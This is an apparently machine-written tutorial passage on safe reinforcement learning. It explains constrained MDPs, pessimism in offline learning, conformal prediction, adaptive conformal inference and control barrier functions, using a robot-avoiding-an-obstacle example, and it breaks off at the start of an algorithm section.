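# Safe reinforcement learning with conformal prediction and conservative offline learning

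## What makes a learning agent take unsafe actions?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns from experience which actions earn the most reward. Engineers apply it to board games, robots, power systems and medical treatment, and lately to fine-tuning large language models. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep some measure of harm, such as collisions or overdoses, within a limit.

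A learning agent may take unsafe actions because its designers wrote a safety limit that still permits the harm they meant to prevent, or because it cannot find out that an action is dangerous without trying it. The most persistent problem is estimation error. The agent chooses actions by estimating their outcomes, and those estimates are poor where data are scarce. If it then searches for the action with the best estimated outcome, it tends to pick one whose estimate is too optimistic.

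### States, actions, rewards and costs

Suppose a robot has to cross a room to a goal without hitting an obstacle. At each time step, the agent observes a state $s$ (the robot's position and speed) and picks an action $a$ (a direction and an acceleration). It receives a reward $r(s,a)$, which is 1 on reaching the goal and 0 at every other step. The robot then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, which the agent does not know in advance. This is a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state.

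To compare policies one needs a score. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define the value function of a policy as the reward it collects on average from a given starting state, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, reaching the goal after 50 steps is worth about 0.61 and after 60 steps about 0.55, so the robot has an incentive to take the shorter route, which may well be the one that passes close to the obstacle. The Q-function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same sum, except that the agent takes action $a$ first, regardless of what the policy would have picked, and follows the policy from the second step. It therefore ranks the actions available to the agent in a given state.

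Nothing so far penalises a collision. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost $c(s,a)$, here 1 for every step on which the robot touches the obstacle and 0 otherwise, and sets a limit on that cost. The agent looks for the policy with the highest reward value among those that stay within the limit. Subtracting collisions from the reward instead would require someone to decide how many collisions a faster crossing is worth. *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) uses one value function and Q-function for reward and a separate pair for cost.

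The cost Q-function matters because a situation usually becomes dangerous before a collision happens. A robot heading for an obstacle too fast to brake has an immediate cost of zero, so an agent that considered only the current step's cost would not avoid that state. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) calls such states potentially unsafe and finds them by working backwards from the end of the episode (one complete run of the task). A state is potentially unsafe at step $h$ if it is potentially unsafe at step $h+1$, or if every available action has some chance of leading to a state that is potentially unsafe at step $h+1$.

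### Three meanings of "safe"

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven ways to write the safety limit. For the methods in later sections, we need to distinguish only three requirements. Let $U$ be the set of unsafe states, in which the robot is in contact with the obstacle. In this section, a constraint violation is a step that the robot spends in $U$.

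The most common requirement bounds the expected cumulative cost by a budget $\xi$, so that $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t]\le\xi$. A second, which looks stricter, bounds the chance of a violation at each step, so that $\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t\in U)\le\delta$ for every $t$. A third, which control engineers call a joint chance constraint, bounds the chance of any violation during the episode, so that $\mathbb{P}_\pi(s_t\in U\text{ for some }t)\le\delta$.

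They come apart easily. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, there is no discounting, and the designers ask for at most 1 expected step of contact, at most a 1% chance of contact at any given step, and at most a 5% chance of any contact during the episode. Here are four policies:

| What the robot does | Expected steps of contact (limit 1) | Highest chance of contact at one step (limit 1%) | Chance of any contact (limit 5%) |
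|---|---|---|---|
| Brushes the obstacle with an independent 1% chance at every step | 1 | 1% | 63% |
| Has a 1% chance of wedging itself against the obstacle for all 100 steps | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Always clips one corner, at step 50 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Has a 4% chance of wedging itself for all 100 steps | 4 | 4% | 4% |

The robot that brushes the obstacle and the robot that wedges itself 1% of the time are equivalent under the first two requirements, even though the first collides in most episodes and the second in one out of a hundred. The robot that clips the corner meets the expected-cost limit despite colliding every time. The robot with a 4% chance of getting stuck exceeds that limit, although it meets the episode-wide one.

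If the chance of any violation during an episode is at most $\delta$, the chance at each step is too. The chance of any violation also cannot exceed the sum of the chances at the individual steps, which equals the expected number of unsafe steps. Wachi and colleagues use this inequality (Boole's) to show that an undiscounted budget of $\delta$ expected unsafe steps guarantees an episode-wide risk of at most $\delta$. This condition can be much stricter than necessary. To secure a 5% limit this way, the designers would have to allow only 0.05 expected steps of contact, which would rule out the robot that gets stuck 1% of the time, even though its episode-wide risk is a fifth of the limit. The argument also fails once the cost is discounted. With $\gamma=0.95$, a certain collision 90 steps into the episode adds only about 0.01 to the discounted cost, well within a budget of 0.05.

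Two other papers reach the same conclusion. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the episode-wide requirement with the average probability of safety over time steps, which is easier to optimise, and notes that meeting the average is necessary but not sufficient for meeting the original requirement. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out that a suitable cost function can make the cumulative limit imply the episode-wide one, but the two are still not equivalent. They therefore extend a policy-optimisation method to constrain the probability of collision directly. They ran the resulting policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone, though they acknowledge that the practical version does not meet all the assumptions of their theorems.

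Xiong and colleagues stress a further problem that arises when costs vary in size. A cumulative limit can allow a disastrous step if many other steps have low costs. For example, a limit that averages 0.1 per step over 100 steps permits 99 steps at a cost of 0.05 and one at the maximum cost of 1.

None of this makes cumulative limits useless. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use must stay below its battery charge until it reaches a charging station, and there the total is exactly what matters. (Even so, a limit on the *expected* total still lets the car run flat on some trips. One can bound the probability of exceeding the charge instead.)

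The episode-wide requirement has its own loophole because it permits some rate of failure. If a crash ends the episode and stops costs from accumulating, a policy that deliberately crashes up to the permitted rate has a lower average cost than one that doesn't. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) documents this effect. In 1,000 simulated runs in one test environment, the standard controller's unsafe trajectories had an average cost of 0.96, compared with 16.38 for its safe ones. With the proposed correction, which optimises performance only over the trajectories that satisfy the constraint, unsafe trajectories had an average cost of 6.85. The standard controller's violations follow from the objective it was given and involve no estimation error.

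### How optimisation picks out errors

Even if the designers have written the right requirement, the agent has to judge from data whether a policy meets it. In the simplest case, there is a single decision: the robot can pass the obstacle on the left (action A) or on the right (action B). A pass has a cost of 1 if the robot touches the obstacle and 0 if not, and the expected cost may be at most 0.2. The agent has tried A 400 times with 32 contacts, so its mean cost is 0.08. It has tried B 4 times without a contact, so its mean cost is 0. A naive learner picks B because its mean cost is lower.

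Four clean passes are weak evidence that B is safe. If B led to contact 40% of the time, it would produce four clean passes in a row with probability $0.6^4\approx0.13$. But an agent that optimises compares many actions. With twenty actions, each with a true contact rate of 40% and four trials, the chance that at least one has a clean record is about 94%. The agent then chooses that action because its record is clean. Each action's estimated contact rate was unbiased before the comparison, but the estimate for the chosen action is biased low.

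Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, show that a large dataset does not by itself stop an agent from choosing a worse action because of a lucky reward. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, and each of the others gives 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise 0. If one of the others appears only once in the dataset and happens to give 1 that time, it has the highest observed mean. They also prove that for any dataset size of 500 or more, there is a problem in which the best action makes up at least about 91% of the data, yet choosing the action with the highest observed mean gives an expected reward nearly 0.3 lower than the best action's.

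In tasks with many steps, errors also spread from state to state. The Q-function satisfies $Q^{\pi}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^{\pi}(s')]$, so the agent bases its estimate for one state on its estimates for the next. If an action looks too good in a rarely visited corner of the room, it raises the estimated value of every state from which the robot can reach that corner. Errors in cost estimates spread the same way, with the sign reversed. If a corner looks harmless because the agent has little data there, the route towards it looks harmless too.

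The remedy is to compare bounds rather than means. Hoeffding's inequality says that after $n$ independent trials with costs between 0 and 1, the true mean exceeds the observed mean by more than $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at most $\delta$. (Chen and colleagues give the two-sided version, with $\ln(2/\delta)$. For safety only an underestimate of the cost does harm, so one side is enough.) With $\delta=0.05$:

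$$\text{A: } 0.08+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 20}{800}}\approx 0.14,\qquad \text{B: } 0+\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 20}{8}}\approx 0.61.$$

Only A is admissible under the budget of 0.2. Judging each option this way, by the worst value consistent with the data, is called pessimism. The worst value is the upper bound for costs and the lower bound for rewards.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact formula. Each bound above holds with 95% confidence on its own. For both to hold together with 95% confidence, we can allow each a 2.5% chance of error, which moves them to about 0.15 and 0.68. Hoeffding's inequality is also rather conservative because it ignores how much the costs vary. For a yes-or-no outcome, an exact calculation gives B an upper bound of 0.53, which is still far over budget.

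Why this works in general is visible in a decomposition from *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets* (2022). Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy, $\hat V$ the estimated value, and $\hat\pi$ the policy with the highest estimate. The loss from choosing $\hat\pi$ is

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)=\big[V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\big].$$

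The middle bracket cannot be positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest estimate. The last bracket is the overestimate of the chosen policy, which selection inflates. If $\hat V$ never exceeds the true value, the last bracket cannot be positive either, and the loss is at most the first bracket, which is how far the estimate for the best policy falls below its true value. Errors about the other policies do not affect this bound. In the bandit problems of Rashidinejad and colleagues (a bandit is a decision problem with no later steps), a Hoeffding penalty of this kind reduces the loss to the order of $\sqrt{\log N/N}$ for $N$ observations, on the same kind of dataset where choosing the highest observed mean fails.

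Pessimism can make an agent reject a good action. In the example, B may be the better action, since a perfectly safe action would also produce four clean passes. But B would need 38 clean passes in a row to bring its upper bound under 0.2.

Pessimism is not the best rule by every standard. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) finds that a greedy choice does better when the score is averaged over many problems that the experimenters draw from a known prior distribution. This doesn't contradict the case for pessimism, because a Bayesian estimate already discounts thin data. With a uniform prior over contact rates, B's estimated rate is 1/6 and A's is about 0.08, so even a greedy learner would pick A. But a good average over possible robots is little help if the prior is wrong or if the robot actually in use hits the obstacle.

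### Learning online and learning offline

Whether the agent can try B another 34 times depends on how it gets its data. In online learning, the agent acts in the environment and learns from what happens. In offline learning, it learns from a fixed dataset and has no further trials. The policy that collected the dataset is called the behaviour policy. For the robot, it might be a human operator with a joystick.

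In online learning, the usual advice is to be optimistic about uncertain actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that this optimism pushes the agent beyond the data it has, while pessimism keeps it within them. An optimistic learner would judge A and B by their lower cost bounds, about 0.02 and 0, and go right. If B is bad, the learner soon finds out, but has some collisions in the process.

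Those collisions are the harm specific to online learning, and an agent that starts with no prior knowledge cannot avoid all of them. Xiong and colleagues show this for their own algorithm, which begins by treating every action as safe and rules actions out as evidence comes in. They prove that, over many steps, the total amount by which costs exceed the safety threshold during training grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. The average per step therefore falls towards zero even though the total keeps growing. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on that rate in the worst case.

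*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) names planetary exploration and healthcare as fields where researchers demand safety at every step of learning. A guarantee that holds only after learning has finished is weaker, and Wachi and colleagues classify algorithms by which of the two guarantees they offer. To guarantee safety throughout learning, the agent needs to start with an action it knows to be safe, a rough model, or prior data.

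Offline learning removes the risk during training because the agent learns from logs without acting. The harm comes at deployment. A useful new policy will differ from the behaviour policy, and wherever it differs, it relies on estimates that are based on few observations and that no trial has corrected before deployment. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives a medical example in which an over-optimistic policy may recommend a treatment that looks effective in limited data but is unproven or unsafe.

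Careful operation makes the gap in the data worse. Because a careful operator avoids the obstacle, the logs contain almost nothing about what happens near it, where a wrong estimate does the most damage. Wei and colleagues observe that some earlier theory for safe offline learning assumes a dataset that covers the states and actions of every candidate policy. Meeting that assumption would require collecting data from every dangerous state and action, which safe offline learning is meant to prevent.

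### Two remedies

One remedy puts a margin around the agent's predictions. Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to build an uncertainty set, a region around each new prediction that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability. The agent acts only if every outcome in the region is safe. For the robot, this amounts to widening the obstacle by the distance its forecasts have tended to miss by. The method is appealing because it requires no knowledge of how the forecasting model works or how the environment behaves. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) uses such sets to pursue the third of the requirements above, a bounded chance of any violation over a whole trajectory, and criticises the usual constrained formulation for securing safety only on average. The guarantee depends on past errors being representative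 of future ones, which is doubtful when an agent keeps changing its policy.

The other remedy applies the reasoning of the two-action example to long tasks and fixed datasets. In an actor-critic method, a critic estimates the value of a policy and an actor uses that estimate to improve the policy. A pessimistic critic gives a policy a low value where the data do not support it, so the actor is not steered toward actions the data do not cover. Importance weights, which reweight observations from the behaviour policy to represent another policy, help the critic find where its estimates fail. Wei and colleagues add a second critic for the cost and aim for a relative guarantee: the new policy should earn at least as much as a known reference policy and be no less safe. Their limit is on expected cumulative cost, so even a perfect guarantee would not determine how often the robot collides.

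## How does conformal prediction turn past errors into an uncertainty set?

Suppose a model uses the robot's current state and a proposed action to predict the gap between the robot and the obstacle one time step later. For one action, it predicts a gap of 40 cm. Whether that is enough room depends on how large the model's errors usually are, which conformal prediction measures on data not used to fit the model. If 95% of those errors were 12 cm or less, the uncertainty set is roughly 28 to 52 cm.

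That is nearly the whole method. The remaining details are how to make the 95% exact when there are few past errors, and what the 95% is a percentage of.

### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out as a short recipe. Engineers divide their data in two, fit the forecasting model $\hat f$ on one part, and hold back the other part as calibration data. Let $x$ be the input (the state and proposed action) and $y$ the outcome (the gap one step later). Then:

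1. Choose a nonconformity score $s(x,y)$, which is larger the worse the prediction missed. The simplest is the absolute error, $|y-\hat f(x)|$.
2. Compute the score of each of the $n$ calibration observations and sort them.
3. Choose an error rate $\alpha$ and let $\hat q$ be the $k$-th smallest score, where $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
4. For a new input $x$, return every outcome whose score would be at most $\hat q$. With the absolute error, this is the interval $[\hat f(x)-\hat q,\ \hat f(x)+\hat q]$.

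With 99 calibration observations and $\alpha=0.05$, $k=100\times0.95=95$. If the 95th smallest error is 12 cm, a forecast of 40 cm becomes an interval from 28 to 52 cm.

The guarantee is that the set contains the true outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The proof takes only a few lines. The outcome lies in the set exactly when its own score is at most $\hat q$. Put the 99 calibration scores and the new score in one line, from smallest to largest, and assume there are no ties. If the 100 observations are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It is at most the 95th smallest calibration score exactly when it takes one of the first 95, which has probability 95/100. In general,

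$$\mathbb{P}\big(y_{\text{new}}\in C(x_{\text{new}})\big)=\frac{k}{n+1}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha,$$

and the rounding adds at most $1/(n+1)$.

The proof holds however inaccurate the model is. A poor model makes large errors, so its intervals are wide, but the coverage is the same.

The $n+1$ in the formula matters when there are few scores. The ordinary 95th percentile of 20 scores is the 19th smallest, and a new score falls at or below it with probability 19/21, about 90%. The conformal rule uses the 20th instead, which gives 20/21, about 95%. With 18 scores, the rule requires the 19th smallest, which doesn't exist. Even the largest score is too small for a 5% error rate, because a new score exceeds it with probability 1/19, or 5.3%. So $\hat q$ is infinite and the set contains every possible gap. A finite set therefore requires at least 19 scores at $\alpha=0.05$ and at least 99 at $\alpha=0.01$.

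Coverage holds for any score, but a bad score can make the sets too large to be useful. The absolute error gives the same 12 cm margin whether the robot is crawling or moving at full speed. If engineers have a rough estimate $u(x)$ of each forecast's uncertainty, they can instead use the score $|y-\hat f(x)|/u(x)$, which produces the interval $\hat f(x)\pm\hat q\,u(x)$. With $\hat q=1.8$, the margin is 3.6 cm where $u$ is 2 cm and 14.4 cm where $u$ is 8 cm. The guarantee holds even if $u$ is inaccurate, but the margins will then be too wide for some forecasts and too narrow for others.

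For safety, the designers may care only about forecasts that are too optimistic. They can then use the signed error $\hat f(x)-y$ as the score, which gives a lower limit on the gap but no upper limit. The margin is never larger than with the absolute error, because forecasts that were too cautious get negative scores.

### What the 95% averages over

The proof treats both the calibration data and the new observation as random, so the 95% is an average over both, called marginal coverage. An engineer who plans to use one calibration set for a year might want to know the coverage for that particular set, which can differ from 95%.

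Angelopoulos and Bates show how coverage varies from one calibration set to another. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution and no scores are tied, the coverage that a calibration set gives over infinitely many new observations follows a Beta distribution with parameters $n+1-l$ and $l$, where $l$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. With $n=99$ calibration observations and $\alpha=0.05$, this is Beta(95, 5), which has a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of calibration sets give coverage below 95%, and one in forty gives less than 90%. With 1,000 calibration observations, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider enough for most purposes, the standard deviation drops to 0.7 points.

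Taking a higher rank also gives more certainty. If the engineers use the 98th smallest of their 99 scores instead of the 95th, about 96% of calibration sets give coverage of at least 95%. They need at least 59 scores to have 95% confidence in at least 95% coverage, while 19 is enough for the guarantee of 95% coverage on average.

These calculations require independent observations. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) point out in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that exchangeability is enough to guarantee average coverage, but not to determine how coverage varies between calibration sets. Suppose we shuffle the numbers 1 to 100, then use the first 99 as calibration scores and the last as the new score. The shuffled numbers are exchangeable, and the set covers the new score in 95% of shuffles. But the first 99 numbers determine the last one, so coverage for any given calibration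 set is either 0% or 100%.

The average over new observations is a more serious problem for safety. Suppose the robot spends 95% of its time on open floor and 5% beside the obstacle. An interval that always contains the true gap on open floor and never does beside the obstacle has exactly 95% marginal coverage. The designers want conditional coverage, which is a 95% chance of containing the true gap at each input.

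No method can provide that in general. The same textbook proves that if a procedure guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution, and the inputs vary continuously, then at every input it must return an infinitely long interval with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This is because the robot almost never sees exactly the same input twice, so it has too little data to rule out unusual behaviour at the next one.

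Engineers can get a weaker guarantee by sorting inputs into a few groups, such as "open floor" and "beside the obstacle", and calibrating each group separately. Coverage then holds on average within each group. Each group needs at least 19 scores of its own, so if only 5% of the data come from beside the obstacle, engineers need about 380 calibration observations in total. With 99 observations, only about five would come from beside the obstacle, and the set there would be infinite, which is correct because five observations can't support a 95% guarantee. When there is too little data to calibrate each group separately, Angelopoulos and Bates suggest checking each group's coverage on held-out data and reporting the lowest figure.

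### Bounding an expected loss

So far, an outcome has counted only as inside or outside the set, so a gap 1 mm below the lower limit is a miss just like one 20 cm below it. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to errors of different sizes.

Let $\lambda$ be a setting that makes the system more cautious as it increases, such as the margin in centimetres that the robot subtracts from its forecast. Each calibration observation $i$ has a loss $L_i(\lambda)$, no greater than some maximum $B$. For the robot, the loss might be the amount by which the forecast overstated the gap beyond the margin, divided by 10 cm and capped at 1. Conformal risk control chooses the smallest margin for which

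$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+B}{n+1}\ \le\ \alpha.$$

The extra $B$ is the largest possible loss, used in place of the new observation's loss because that loss is not yet known. If no $\lambda$ satisfies the condition, the method uses the most cautious setting. With this choice of $\lambda$, the expected loss on the new observation is at most $\alpha$.

With 99 observations, $B=1$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the calibration losses can add up to at most 4. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, at most four of the 99 scores can exceed $\lambda$, so the smallest such $\lambda$ is the 95th smallest score, as in split conformal prediction. With the graded loss, eight overshoots of 5 cm would also add up to 4, so the robot can use a narrower margin.

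The proof compares $\hat\lambda$, the chosen setting, with $\lambda'$, the setting one would choose if the new observation's loss were known. Since $\hat\lambda$ is calculated using the largest possible value for that loss, it is at least as cautious as $\lambda'$. At $\lambda'$ the average of all $n+1$ losses is at most $\alpha$, and by exchangeability the new observation is equally likely to be any one of them, so its expected loss is at most $\alpha$. The same bound holds at $\hat\lambda$ if more caution never increases the loss. The proof also requires the loss to be continuous from the right and, at the most cautious setting, to be at most $\alpha$ for every observation.

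This condition, monotonicity, can easily fail for a robot, because a wider margin around the obstacle may push the robot's path into the opposite wall. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without monotonicity the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum $B$, whatever $\alpha$ the user chose. The reason is similar to the problem with the twenty barely tried actions in the previous section. If losses can rise and fall as $\lambda$ changes, many separate settings may look acceptable by chance, and the method picks the smallest of them. With monotone losses, the calibration average crosses the limit only once.

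One fix is to replace each loss at $\lambda$ with the highest loss at $\lambda$ or any larger setting. This restores the guarantee, but if the loss is far from monotone, the margin will be too cautious to be of much use. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the monotonicity requirement with a stability condition on the procedure.

In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that an image model missed in pictures of the gut. They used 1,000 calibration images and 781 test images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Because the mean was so close to the limit, many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. As with the expected-cost limit in the previous section, an expected loss of 0.05 could mean a total loss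 one time in twenty.

### Why data from a moving agent are not exchangeable

If 100 forecast errors are exchangeable, the largest is equally likely to come at any of the 100 steps. But if the robot crosses open floor for 99 steps and then accelerates past the obstacle, the largest error will probably come at the last step, so the errors are not exchangeable. If every error on open floor is under 3 cm and every error beside the obstacle is over 3 cm, an interval calibrated on the first 99 steps misses the true value at every step from step 100 onwards. Choosing a smaller $\alpha$ doesn't help unless it makes the interval infinite.

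The states of any moving object would violate exchangeability to some extent, because each state depends on the one before. Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025) note in *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* that forecasting a dynamical system over time easily leads to such violations.

A learning agent chooses its actions using the data it has already collected, so its past observations influence what it observes next. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) calls this feedback covariate shift. For example, the robot may learn that a route past the obstacle is faster and start to use it, although the calibration data contain almost no such passes. Picking the action with the best forecast also favours actions whose forecasts are too optimistic, as in the previous section, and the agent observes outcomes only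 for the actions it takes. Engineers can sometimes correct for the shift by reweighting the old data if they know the probability of each action under the old and new policies.

### Widening the set after a miss

A different response is to stop assuming anything about where the data come from and to correct the sets as the errors arrive. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a rule for this that takes one line. At each step $t$, build the conformal set with a working error rate $\alpha_t$ in place of the target $\alpha$. Then observe the outcome, let $e_t$ be 1 if the set missed it and 0 if not, and update:

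$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\delta(\alpha-e_t).$$

Here $\delta$ is a step size (in the previous section it was a failure probability). After a miss, $\alpha_t$ falls by $\delta(1-\alpha)$ and the next set is wider. After a hit, it rises by $\delta\alpha$ and the next set is narrower. With a target miss rate $\alpha$ of 5%, one miss lowers $\alpha_t$ as much as 19 hits raise it, so the changes cancel when one outcome in twenty is a miss.

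Since $\alpha_t$ is no longer a real error rate, it can leave the range from 0 to 1. Gibbs and Candès define the set as infinite when $\alpha_t<0$ and empty when $\alpha_t>1$. The guarantee depends on this convention. An infinite set cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ can only rise once it is negative. Each step is smaller than $\delta$, so $\alpha_t$ never falls below $-\delta$. Similarly, an empty set always misses, so $\alpha_t$ can only fall once it is above 1, and it never exceeds $1+\delta$.

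Now add up the updates from step 1 to step $T$. The intermediate values of $\alpha_t$ cancel (the sum telescopes), which leaves

$$\alpha_{T+1}=\alpha_1+\delta\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\alpha-e_t),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t-\alpha=\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\delta T}.$$

The left-hand side of the second equation is the observed miss rate minus the target. On the right, $\alpha_{T+1}$ lies between $-\delta$ and $1+\delta$, so

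$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\delta}{\delta T}.$$

As $T$ grows, the adaptive rule's miss rate converges to $\alpha$ for every sequence of data, including one that an opponent chooses to cause as many misses as possible. This guarantee involves no probability, so it applies only to the frequency of misses over a long run and not to any single step. Split conformal prediction does give a probability for the next outcome, provided the data are exchangeable, and *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction (2025)* accordingly describes the adaptive rule's guarantee as the weaker one.

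A short trace shows how the rule behaves. Let the target, the starting value and the step size all be 0.05, with 99 calibration scores, and let the first two outcomes be misses. Gibbs and Candès use the ordinary percentile of the scores, without the $n+1$:

| Step | $\alpha_t$ | Margin | Outcome | $\alpha_{t+1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 95th smallest score | miss | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | largest score | miss | −0.045 |
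| 3 | −0.045 | infinite | hit | −0.0425 |
| 20 | −0.0025 | infinite | hit | 0 |
| 21 | 0 | largest score | | |

Two misses in a row make the set infinite, and it then takes 18 hits to bring $\alpha_t$ back to zero. With the $n+1$ rule from split conformal prediction, which Zhou and colleagues use, a single miss is enough. At $\alpha_t=0.0025$, a finite set requires at least 399 scores under that rule, so with 99 scores the set is infinite for three steps, starting at step 2.

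An infinite set always contains the truth, but it doesn't help the robot choose an action, because it includes a possible collision for every action. The robot therefore needs a fallback, such as braking. If the engineers instead cap the margin at the largest score they have seen, the set can keep missing the truth while $\alpha_t$ is negative, so $\alpha_t$ can keep falling and the proof no longer applies.

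What does the bound say about a run of realistic length? Zhou and colleagues simulate a mobile robot with $\alpha=0.05$ and episodes of 300 steps, though they don't report their step size. With the values from the trace, the bound after 300 steps is

$$\frac{0.95+0.05}{0.05\times300}=\frac1{15}\approx0.067.$$

The bound allows a miss rate of about 0.12, or 35 misses where the target is 15. It comes within one percentage point of the target after 2,000 steps.

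This bound is too pessimistic, however, for a robot that starts at $\alpha_1=0.05$. The 0.95 in the numerator is the room for $\alpha_t to rise, which it does when there are too few misses. Too many misses make $\alpha_t$ fall, so only the room to fall limits the excess. Putting $\alpha_{T+1}\ge-\delta$ into the exact equation gives an excess of at most $(0.05+0.05)/15\approx0.007$, or at most 17 misses in 300 steps. The published bound is looser because it covers both too many and too few misses, from any starting value. Like the published bound, the tighter one holds only if the robot uses infinite sets when the rule requires them.

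Even if there are only 15 misses in 300 steps, all 15 could come during the pass by the obstacle, because the rule counts a miss there the same as one on open floor. It also counts harmless misses, such as a gap larger than the upper limit of a two-sided interval. A rule that ignores the data would meet the long-run target exactly if it returned an infinite set 19 times out of 20 and an empty set the other time.

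The rule keeps narrowing the set during a long run of hits. If the forecasts became perfect, $\alpha_t$ would rise from 0.05 to 1 in 380 steps, the set would become empty, and there would be a miss. From then on, about one step in twenty would be a miss, even though the forecasts contained no error. This is correct behaviour for a statistician who wants intervals of the right width, but a robot designer would presumably prefer to cap $\alpha_t$ and accept fewer misses than the target.

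The step size determines how quickly the rule adapts. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments, a tenth of the value in the trace. They forecast the daily volatility of share prices with a target error rate of 10%, calibrating on the previous 1,250 trading days, and measured coverage over moving windows of 500 days. With a fixed error rate, coverage strayed far from 90% for some shares, notably those of the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rule, coverage stayed within the range expected from independent misses at a 10% rate. They chose the four shares they feature from twelve because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but they report that the adaptive rule did well on all twelve.

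Those series run for thousands of days, and a small step size gives a weaker guarantee over only 300 steps. With $\alpha=\alpha_1=0.05$ and $\delta=0.005$, the published bound allows a miss rate of 69% after 300 steps, and the one-sided calculation allows 26 misses, or about 9%. A larger step size corrects errors sooner, but it makes the sets swing between too wide and too narrow.

The swings don't die out with a constant step size. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues state a theorem to this effect for a closely related rule, which adjusts the margin directly instead of adjusting $\alpha_t$; the proof is in a separate paper. Under that rule, a constant step size makes the chance of covering the next outcome come arbitrarily close to 0 and then to 1, repeatedly, even if the data are independent draws from a single distribution. If the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, slightly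 faster than $1/\sqrt t$, coverage settles at the target, provided the distribution of scores settles too. But by step 10,000 such a step is less than a hundredth of its original size, so if the robot then moves to a new room, its margin will be slow to widen.

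## How do these sets block unsafe actions while the agent learns?

Zhou and colleagues build the forecast's margin into a test that every action must pass before the robot carries it out. They apply the test throughout training, while the robot is still learning how it moves. Their method combines the adaptive rule from the previous section with a control barrier function, a standard control engineering tool. In this section, a constraint violation is a step that ends in an unsafe state.

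### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function $h$ gives each state a number, which is nonnegative if the state is safe and negative if it isn't. In one of the simulations, the obstacle is a disc of radius 0.6 and the state $s$ is the robot's position relative to the centre of the disc. There, $h(s)=\lVert s\rVert^2-0.6^2$. An action meets the barrier condition if

$$h(s_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(s_t),\qquad 0<\eta\le 1.$$

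Zhou and colleagues set $\eta=0.5$ for this robot, so its barrier value can fall by at most half in one step. If the robot starts in a safe state and meets the condition at every step, then $h(s_t)\ge(1-\eta)^t h(s_0)\ge0$, and it never enters the disc. A smaller $\eta$ makes the robot slow down earlier. With $\eta=1$, the condition only requires the next state to be safe.

This argument assumes that some available action meets the condition in every safe state. The simulated robot can change its velocity instantly, so it can always turn away in time. A heavy robot can't, so a barrier function based on distance alone would be wrong for it. The function would be positive even when the robot was close to the obstacle and moving too fast to brake. Designers would have to include speed, for example by subtracting the braking distance from the gap. The barrier function in the pendulum simulation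 depends on the angle and the angular velocity.

### One step of the algorithm

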